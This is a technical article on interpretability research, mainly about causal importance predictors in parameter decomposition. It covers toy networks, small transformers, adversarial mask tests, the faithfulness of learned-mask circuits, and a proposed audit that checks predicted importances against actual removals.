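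The 2025 toy experiments used a fixed $p$ of 1 or 2. The 2026 method lowers $p$ steadily from 2 to 0.4, which is called annealing. The number of subcomponents with nonzero importance starts high and falls as $p$ does, so a count taken partway through training is a poor guide to the final one.

### One small network per subcomponent

In the 2025 method, each subcomponent has its own causal importance function. The function's only input is the subcomponent's inner activation $V_c^\top x$, a single number. In most of the toy experiments, the function has one hidden layer of 16 neurons and 49 parameters in total.

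This is enough when the inner activation shows whether the subcomponent is needed. In the toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions, a column of the matrix matters when its feature is present, and its inner activation is large exactly then.

The design is too weak when a subcomponent's importance depends on something else in the network. Suppose that D is active on inputs 1 and 2, that E is active on inputs 2 and 3, and that either can supply the same unit. D is needed on input 1 and E on input 3. Either would be enough on input 2, but each small network gets the same number there as on its other input, so it has to return 1 again. The resulting list of important subcomponents is valid but longer than necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in the 2025 paper and suggest giving the function information from the whole network, including later layers.

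With text, a function that predicts importance from each position separately also has to give the same importance to any two positions with the same activations, although a later word may draw on only one of them. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example of a phrase that contains the word "bank" twice, where both occurrences can reach a weight matrix with the same activations.

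Christensen and Smith therefore put a small single-head attention layer in front of the per-subcomponent networks. The layer gathers information from the other positions, and each network receives this along with the activation at its own position. Learned position markers let the function distinguish identical words in different places. On a toy task with sequences of 64 tokens, training ran at 10 steps a second, compared with 12 for the single-number version. With 1,024 tokens, it ran at 6 steps a second, compared with 9 for the single-number version.

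### A predictor larger than the model

For their language model, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all the separate functions with one transformer. At each position it receives the activations that enter all 24 weight matrices, 27,648 numbers in total, after rescaling each matrix's activations to a standard size. It compresses them into a vector of 2,048 numbers, processes the vectors in eight layers, and returns 38,912 importances. The published dimensions imply a parameter count (leaving out a few small terms) of

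$$27{,}648 \cdot 2{,}048 + 8\,\big(4 \cdot 2{,}048^2 + 2 \cdot 2{,}048 \cdot 8{,}192\big) + 2{,}048 \cdot 38{,}912 \approx 539 \text{ million}$$

The predictor is eight times as large as the target model, which has 67 million parameters. Predicting all the importances for a text takes about as much computation as eight runs of the target model, but removing the subcomponents one by one takes millions of runs.

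This predictor attends in both directions, so the importance of a subcomponent at one word can depend on later words, even though the target model reads only from left to right. Later words are relevant because the reconstruction loss covers every position, and a subcomponent that stores something at an early word matters only if a later position uses it. The importance of a subcomponent at the word "Mary" can therefore change when someone adds another sentence to the text. To explain one particular prediction, a researcher should probably end the text where the model makes that prediction.

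A larger predictor also has more capacity to perform part of the target model's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that their method should be compatible with any way of predicting importances, however complicated. They contrast this with sparse autoencoders, where a feature that only a very complex function can detect may not really be present in the network.

The argument is sound in principle, because removing the subcomponents that the predictor rates as unimportant must not substantially change the output. The language model's importances don't meet this condition under adversarial masks, so the predictor's size remains a reasonable concern.

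### A penalty on frequent use

A single subcomponent can do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent took part in one computation when its inner activation was strongly positive and in another when it was strongly negative. The minimality loss doesn't discourage such mergers. If each job comes up at 100 positions and the two never coincide, one merged subcomponent is important at 200 positions, which is the same total as two separate subcomponents important at 100 positions each.

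The 2026 method therefore adds a frequency penalty. If $s$ is the sum of $g^p$ for one subcomponent over all positions in a batch, its combined penalty is proportional to

$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s \log_2(1+s)$$

The merged subcomponent now has a penalty of 965, and the two separate ones have a combined penalty of 866, so splitting lowers the penalty. More generally, each doubling of a subcomponent's frequency adds about half a unit to the penalty for each use. Because $s$ is a sum over the batch, a larger batch also increases the penalty per use.

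Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, but they give a reason for the logarithm. Storing a subcomponent with limited precision causes a small error each time the model uses it. A subcomponent used more often therefore needs more digits to keep the total error constant, and the number of extra digits grows with the logarithm of the frequency.

The published training figures can be used to estimate how much each nonzero importance adds to the loss. At the end of training, the combined penalty averaged 1,102 per position, or about 5.4 for each of the 205 subcomponents with a nonzero importance. Its weight in the total loss was 0.0002. Keeping one more subcomponent at one position therefore added roughly 0.001 nats. This was worthwhile only if it reduced the weighted reconstruction losses by at least that much, so the training objective permitted any smaller error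 from leaving the subcomponent out.

### Toy networks with known mechanisms

The toy networks with five and forty features are the cleanest test. The subcomponents found by the 2025 method matched the columns of the known matrix in both direction and length, averaging 0.993 and 1.010 times the correct length. Braun and colleagues' method gave a ratio of about 0.9. The improvement makes sense because the new penalty applies to the importances and doesn't push the subcomponents to shrink.

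A harder toy network computes $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons. The method split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each input and each spread over many neurons. The matrix has a rank of at most 50, so the method found twice as many parts as a standard matrix factorization could. Because the researchers supplied exactly 100 subcomponents, this count is weaker evidence that the method worked than the match between each subcomponent and the neurons that the network uses for one input.

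Training kept 50 subcomponents for the matrix that carries the results out of the neurons, and many of them were important whichever input was present. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret this as a single mechanism that passes on everything at once. Braun and colleagues had split the same matrix into about 100 parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen limit on the number of active components. They acknowledge that they were originally unsure which answer was right, so they were using the method to settle the question rather than to reproduce a known answer.

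Versions with the neurons spread over two or three layers gave similar results. Here the researchers supplied 400 and 500 subcomponents per matrix, and training found one mechanism for each of the 100 or 102 inputs, so the count is informative. But the results varied with the random starting point. Bhagat and colleagues have argued that networks of this type probably don't compute in superposition, which would make them a poorer stand-in for language models.

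### Small transformers

Christensen and Smith tested their version on a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer, and no multilayer perceptrons. Each sequence contains a special marker twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed the first marker. Researchers know how this kind of network solves the task. In the first layer, the token after the first marker attends to that marker, which adds information about the preceding token to its representation. In the second layer, the final marker attends to that token and copies it. The head in the second layer is called an induction head.

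The decomposition recovered this circuit. Each matrix had 100 subcomponents available, but training used just one in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix. Their importances were high mostly at the expected positions. The second value matrix used 11, with about five active at a time. This is plausible because the matrix has to convey which of 128 tokens to copy, and one direction can't do that reliably.

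With the importances as masks, the output was nearly identical to the original, with a loss of about 0.0001, but the computation did not match perfectly. The attention pattern differed by only 0.002 nats in the second layer, but by 0.385 nats in the first. Christensen and Smith trained only on the prediction for the final token, so attention could change at positions that don't affect that prediction, which may explain the larger difference in the first layer.

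Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2-small, but on only two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Here each small network read the full activation vector at its own position, without the attention layer. With so few examples, training can build a new shortcut from weights that neither sentence needs, typically in the last layer. To prevent this, they masked a random subset of layers at each step and left the rest of the original model in place. A shortcut then fails whenever its layer is not in use, or clashes with the original layers.

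Training kept 96 subcomponents. Two of them, in the first layer's perceptron, responded only to parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one responded only to "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original weights made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the sentence about the other.

Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where the model stores these facts, but they may instead have damaged its ability to recognize the names. They point out that the edited model still names Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, but that prompt doesn't contain his name, so it hardly tests the part they edited. A prompt about his nationality or age would be more informative.

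### The 2026 language model

No one knows the true mechanisms of the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, so the decomposition can't be scored in the same way. The table shows how many subcomponents remained in each layer after training.

| Layer | Supplied | Live | Important at an average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
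| 4 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent is "live" if its average importance is above one in a million, and "important" if it has any importance above 0. Bushnaq and colleagues usually find a sharp gap between subcomponents that are in use and those that fell out of use during training, which makes the cut-off for "live" less arbitrary. The 205 important subcomponents are about 1% of the matrices' combined rank. This percentage is more informative than their share of the live subcomponents, because it doesn't depend on how many subcomponents the researchers supplied.

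Many subcomponents have a recognizable role. For example, one in a query matrix responds to certain forms of "to be", and together with one in a key matrix it detects "it" followed by such a verb. These roles make the decomposition more useful, but they don't show that the importances are right, because a subcomponent can have a clear meaning on inputs where the model doesn't need it. In the 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a check with a known answer, inserting an identity matrix into a language model to see whether the decomposition recovers it as one mechanism.

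### Learning from measured outcomes

A predictor can also learn directly from the results of interventions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to state in words what activation patching would do to a target model.

The researchers studied Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, using factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". For each prompt, they took the activations at one word of a matching sentence, such as one about Rome, and inserted them into a block of neighbouring layers. They recorded whether the model's answer changed and, if so, what it changed to. The explainer model had to predict this result from the prompt, the position, the layers and the inserted activations. The researchers balanced the examples so that the answer changed in half of them.

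| Explainer | Right about whether the answer changes (F1) | Right about the new output | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 80.2 | 71.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 73.9 | 65.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 24.4 | 18.8% | 5.0% |

F1 is a score out of 100 that here weights changed and unchanged answers equally. Random guessing would score about 50, which is a fairer baseline than the untrained model's 24.4. Training helps, but the best explainer still gets more than a third of the full results wrong.

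Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, because Qwen explains itself better than Llama explains Qwen. Their other experiments suggest that having similar internal representations matters more than whether the explainer is the same model. When the task was to describe in words what activates a feature of Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B did just as well (77.0 out of 100) as Llama-3.1-8B itself (76.2). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations.

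The same task gives the best evidence of generalization. The explainer was trained on sparse autoencoder features, but it also described whole activation vectors better than a method that copies the description of the most similar training feature (49.7 against 38.9 on a measure of how well a description predicts activations). With 0.8% of the training features, it reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores. The patching results provide narrower evidence because training and testing used the same kind of factual sentence.

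An explainer's predictions can be checked against measured outcomes, which gives it a known error rate on the exact question it answers. The causal importance function lacks this. But each outcome describes only one intervention, so a predictor that perfectly learned the effect of removing each component alone would still miss redundancy like that of D and E. Covering joint removals would require examples of them, and researchers could measure only a small sample. Li and colleagues see their explainers as a fast complement to direct experiments, and advise checking the explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

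## Checking predicted importance against actual removals

A causal importance function can miss a part the output needs by giving it low importance, or raise a false alarm by giving high importance to a part the output doesn't need. Misses do more harm than false alarms, which only make explanations longer than necessary. When the function misses a part, an explanation leaves out some of the computation, and an edit that looked safe changes the output.

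### Which removal exposes which mistake

Suppose a predictor assigns an importance of 1 to A, B, D and F in the six-component network, and 0 to C and E. The 0 for C is a miss, and the 1 for F is a false alarm.

| Removed | Output | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | the predictor missed C |
| D | 3 | no verdict yet |
| F | 3 | no verdict yet |
| D and E | 2 | D is needed once E is gone |
| F and E | 3 | F is still not needed |

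Researchers look for important parts that the predictor missed by removing the parts predicted to be ablatable. Removing C alone is enough here, but when the effects of missed parts cancel, as those of A and B do, the removals have to vary independently to detect them.

False alarms take more work to detect. Removing F from the intact network changes nothing, but neither does removing D, which the predictor correctly marked as important because it had marked E as ablatable. Only removing E as well distinguishes D from F. A test for false alarms therefore has to remove the component in question together with different subsets of the parts that the predictor marks as ablatable.

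If removing parts that were predicted to be ablatable causes harm even once, the predictor missed something. Any number of harmless removals still leaves open whether it did. A suspected false alarm, where a part predicted to be important may not be, can't be confirmed by removals. One harmful removal shows that the part was needed, but even if every tested removal is harmless, the part might matter in some untested combination.

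Most of the evidence about the small language model comes from random and adversarial masks. These masks remove only parts predicted to be ablatable, so they can detect important parts that the predictor missed, but not unimportant parts that it marked as important.

### Fitting importances to a single prompt

Another check is to fit new importances for a single prompt while keeping the subcomponents frozen, as Bushnaq and colleagues did. This fit covers only one prediction at one position, while the predictor has to account for the model's whole output at every position.

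The fit starts from the predictor's own values. An optimizer lowers the importance of each subcomponent that the predictor scored above 0 on the prompt, as far as the prediction allows. All other subcomponents stay at 0. The fit can therefore remove false positives and parts that matter only for other predictions, but it can't recover a part the predictor missed. If the predictor had missed C in the worked network, C would have stayed at 0.

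The adversarial search also chooses masks only for the eligible subcomponents, and the rest get random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues imposed this limit because a search on a single prompt could exploit noise in thousands of inactive subcomponents, and their usual remedy of sharing masks across many texts doesn't work with one prompt. That is a good reason, but at an average position the limit excludes about 98% of the live subcomponents from both the fit and the search.

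### The princess and the prince

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. For this prompt, one fit kept 150 subcomponents (counted separately at each position) and a more lenient one kept six, as described in the section on fitted masks. Bushnaq and colleagues also fitted the matching prompt about a prince, where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The table shows the probability of the right pronoun when they tested each set.

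| Masks in the test | Princess, 150 kept | Princess, 6 kept | Prince, 160 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted importances used as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.998 |
| Adversarial, four steps | 0.443 | below 0.0005 | 0.383 |

The six subcomponents form two routes. One carries female gender information from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other responds to the verb and raises the probability of pronouns. Both appear in the larger set, where they have the strongest attributions. Ablating one of the six from the intact model changes the model's top prediction to "his", which confirms part of this account.

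The smaller set wrongly implies that every other component can be ablated. A four-step attack cuts the probability of "her" at least a thousandfold. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six components in the set can produce "her" but can't suppress other pathways that favour different words.

Random masks didn't detect this problem. Fitting with them didn't prevent it either, since a set fitted with random masks alone, which had 14 subcomponents, also fell below 0.0005 under attack. Random masks revealed more on a new prompt that replaced the princess with a lady. The six subcomponents alone still gave "her" a probability of 0.895 on that prompt, but under random masks it dropped to 0.275.

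The larger set holds up much better, though its 0.443 is still below the model's own 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues take the shortfall as a sign that the set doesn't capture all the relevant computation. The true gap could be larger, because the attack was short, matched the one used in the fit, and did not change the ineligible subcomponents.

They also argue that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, because the optimizer would have pruned any that didn't. This is inferred, not tested, and a first check for false alarms would take only 150 forward passes, each with one subcomponent removed. The comparison with the prince gives some indirect support, because 95 of the 150 appear at the same position in both sets, and the subcomponents that carry femaleness are absent from the prince's set, as they should be.

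### The closing bracket

The second case is the prompt `< u , v >`, where the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after `v`. The fit with adversarial masks kept 158 subcomponents. Two of them, in the perceptrons of the last two layers, made the strongest direct contributions to the bracket. Removing one from the intact model lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

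On a log scale, the separate removals worsened the prediction by 1.24 and 0.81 nats, 2.05 in total, while the joint removal worsened it by 2.48. Each subcomponent therefore matters somewhat more when the other has been removed, a mild form of the redundancy between D and E. Both are clearly needed, so neither is a false alarm.

Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the second layer's attention outputs at `v`, the position where the model makes its prediction. In the original model, the probability of the bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same outputs from the fitted set, using the importances as masks, the probability stayed at about 1, so a researcher using this test would have concluded that the second layer's attention was irrelevant. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021.

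An attack lowers the probability whatever the researcher has removed, which makes the close match between 0.021 and 0.015 less impressive. A better test would also include a removal that barely affects the intact model and check that it barely affects the attacked set too. Two output subcomponents in the last attention layer could serve as this removal. They are among the three that the fitted set keeps at `v`, and removing them from the intact model lowers the probability only to 0.498. They are also the best candidates for false alarms in this example, although a small real contribution would explain the result equally well.

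In the princess pronoun case, the lenient fit used a much heavier penalty on importances than the strict fit, which could by itself have made its set smaller. For the bracket, the penalty was only twice as heavy, yet the lenient fit kept 14 subcomponents and the strict one kept 158. When Bushnaq and colleagues fitted the model's weaker prediction of a bracket after `u`, using adversarial masks and the same penalty as the lenient fit, 162 subcomponents remained. The choice of masks therefore seems to account for most of the difference in size.

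### How a mask can supply the answer

With the importances as masks, the 150 subcomponents give "her" a probability of 1.000, although the intact model is far from certain. The mask creates the extra confidence by removing the model's evidence for other possible words.

The intact worked network outputs 3, but keeping only A, C and D gives 6, and keeping only B gives −3. By choosing suitable masks, an optimizer can produce a particular output within that range, even one the intact network never produces. The optimizer is given the desired answer, so its choice of which parts to keep can carry that answer into the network.

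The pronoun prompts contain a real example. The lenient fit for the prince also kept six subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model predicted "his", although a different set of six produces "her" on the same text. They suggest that the model predicts "his" unless something contradicts it, which may well be right. But neither set on its own shows how the intact model balances the two pronouns to arrive at 0.586 for "her".

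The scoring rule makes the problem worse. These fits were scored on the probability they gave the correct next word, so the optimizer could improve the score by exceeding the model's own confidence. A probability of 1.000 for "her" implies a KL divergence of at least 2.4 nats from the model's real output. Bushnaq and colleagues also describe scoring the fit by its KL divergence from the target model's output, which would not reward this overconfidence and seems better for explaining what a model does. This method would still need adversarial masks, because a wrong set of parts can reproduce the right distribution.

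### How much circuit research this affects

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem is likely wherever researchers use masks to choose a subset of a network without an adversarial test, which they say covers a large fraction of the work on finding circuits. The mechanism they describe applies to any search for the smallest set that performs a task, because such a search favours sets that omit opposing parts.

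Their direct evidence is much narrower, coming from a few short prompts in one small model, and each fit had to match only one prediction. Most learned-mask methods fit one mask to many examples, so the mask has much less room to encode an answer. A mask that has to produce "her" for some prompts and "his" for others can't supply either pronoun by itself, although it can still remove parts that lower the model's confidence.

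Some of these methods also include other checks. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) fits masks to the connections between components, then checks whether the method recovers the known circuits of transformers compiled from written programs. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024) fits masks to weights and connections, then tests the resulting circuit by running it alone and by removing it from the full model.

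Removing the circuit is a useful test for false alarms, but it reveals little about missed parts. The six subcomponents for the princess would probably pass this test, since removing just one of them changes the model's top answer. They would also pass when run alone, so a circuit can pass both tests and still omit most of the computation.

Independent criticism of a related method supports the same conclusion. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained models with nearly all their weights at zero and used a learned pruning method to extract small circuits. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the paper's main results with new code but questioned whether the circuits were faithful. One task in the post was to match a pronoun to a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".

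The podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), which carried a reading of the post, lists its four lines of evidence. Pruning achieved a low loss even on a nonsense task. The pruned model could also lack important attention patterns, its parts could play different roles than in the full model, and its circuits might not generalize in the same way. The nonsense task is the strongest evidence, because a low loss on it can't show that the method has found a sensible mechanism. The post concludes that researchers shouldn't judge circuits only by their size and task performance.

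The criticism is convincing for circuits whose only support is a good score with everything else removed. It doesn't show what fraction of published circuits are wrong. A small set of components that can perform a task may be all a researcher wants, as long as nobody presents it as the set the model uses.

### What prediction gives up for speed

The main argument for a predictor is that it saves compute. Training took roughly 100 million masked runs of the model (four for each text), besides the runs of the predictor itself, while a single-prompt fit takes about 12,000. For texts of equal length, training uses as many masked runs as about 8,500 fits, so the predictor is worthwhile only for studying more texts than that. This estimate is calculated from the published settings, not from measured running times. It also understates the compute the fits need, because they use the subcomponents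 that training produces.

Training the predictor and the subcomponents together may also produce subcomponents whose importance is easy to predict but which describe the model less accurately. This is an inference, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't report a direct test of it, such as freezing the subcomponents and training a second predictor with a different design. The small sets for the pronouns and the bracket show that importances can be misleading even when the subcomponents are frozen, so joint training can't be the only source of error.

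Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the subcomponents vary between training runs. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another. The average similarity was 0.28 on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. Training therefore finds some shared structure, but a second run can't be used to check whether the first is correct. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case low similarity wouldn't be a fault.

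Ablations in the small language model give better evidence that the penalty on importances biases them downward. Removing every subcomponent with an importance of exactly 0 raised cross-entropy by 0.22, while partly ablating the others as far as their importances allow added only 0.05. Most of the damage therefore comes from subcomponents with a predicted importance of 0. These figures don't show how many important subcomponents the predictor missed, because many negligible contributions can add up to the same loss.

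The predictor also uses later words, so its ratings of the subcomponents at "lost" could depend on "her" if its input was the whole sentence about the princess. This could affect which subcomponents were eligible for the fit. Whether it does is unknown, but cutting the text after "lost" and comparing the ratings would test it.

The predictor is itself a network that nobody has explained. Researchers can still check its accuracy by comparing its predictions with the measured effects of removing components. But without an explanation, they can't tell in advance where it will fail, so they have to test it on the kinds of input they care about before trusting it.

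The average KL divergence under random masks was 0.242 at the last training step and 0.238 on held-out evaluation text, so the predictor doesn't seem to have memorized its training examples. However, both sets of text came from the same collection of documents. On a different kind of text, the model might use subcomponents that rarely mattered in training, which the penalty has trained the predictor to rate near 0 by default. The predictor would then miss important subcomponents in the cases where an investigator most wants a warning, though this too is an inference.

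### Later tests with actual removals

The most extensive removal test is in Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, which Goodfire published on its website. The paper is mainly about how to group subcomponents into larger components. Grouping subcomponents whose importances rise and fall together recovered the right groups almost perfectly in 20 toy decompositions with known mechanisms (a score of 0.99, where chance is 0), but did no better than chance in a separate set of 27 constructed decompositions.

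Mayner then grouped the subcomponents of the 67-million-parameter model and tested the groups on held-out prompts about brackets and pronouns. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the selected groups lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 nats. Keeping only those groups restored 99.9% of the difference between the fully ablated and the intact model. Gradient-based groups did much worse, and on this prompt restored almost none of this difference.

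The results confirm that predicted importances identify parts the model needs, but the size of the drop is suspicious. A fall of 14.2 nats leaves "her" with a probability at least 30 times lower than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Removing only knowledge about pronouns shouldn't lower the probability that far, so the groups probably include parts the model needs for nearly everything. Mayner's measure of side effects supports this reading, since removing the importance-based groups disrupted unrelated predictions far more than removing the gradient-based ones. Keeping only the groups is also a lenient test, the same one that the six subcomponents passed, and Mayner didn't use adversarial masks.

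Editing the model is a more practical check. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. They measured the side effects on tokens where the predictor had rated this subcomponent unimportant. A conventional fine-tuning method had smaller side effects than the edit when trained on 947 examples, but not when trained on 10. They describe the example as cherry-picked because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons alone.

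There is little evidence from outside Goodfire. A hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuned individual subcomponents of the same model and got better results after switching to a single one whose description mentioned only German. This is some evidence that the subcomponent has the described role, but it doesn't test whether its predicted importance is right on a given input. Christensen and Smith come closest to independently replicating the approach, but they used their own predictors and no adversarial masks. Neither project estimates how often the large predictor misses important parts or marks unimportant ones as important.

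### A short audit

An audit doesn't need to remove everything. It needs a fair sample of removals and a record of both kinds of mistake.

1. Choose about 100 texts that played no part in training, including some of an unfamiliar kind. End each text where the model makes the prediction of interest. Before looking at any results, decide how large a KL divergence from the intact model counts as a material change.
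2. On each text, remove about 300 subcomponents one at a time from those that the predictor rates at 0. Favour subcomponents with a strong activation, because removing an inactive one rarely changes anything, and correct for this choice when estimating the overall rate.
3. Remove all the subcomponents rated at 0 together, then try 100 random masks. Include some combinations that keep the parts needed for other texts, since those are the ones that arise when researchers combine explanations.
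4. Run an adversarial search from a fresh start, with the same masks for all the texts in a batch. Report the damage after several different numbers of steps, along with the step size and batch size.
5. Pick 100 subcomponents that the predictor rates as important. Remove each one under 20 random masks and compare the output with the same masks when it stays in place. Repeat the adversarial search for those that seem unnecessary, and count as probable false alarms the ones that never make a material difference.
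6. Report missed parts and false alarms separately for each kind of text, with the typical and the largest damage from a missed part. List failures under joint removal separately too, because they show that something in the removed set was needed without showing which part.

An evaluation should report missed subcomponents as a count per position as well as a percentage. At an average position in the small language model, the predictor labels about 9,770 live subcomponents unimportant and keeps 205, so an error rate of 0.1% among those labeled unimportant would mean about ten missed subcomponents.

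With these sample sizes, the audit takes roughly 300,000 forward passes, not counting any repeated adversarial searches. At 1,000 passes a second, that is about five minutes. Removing every subcomponent one at a time on one full-length text would take five and a half hours at that rate.
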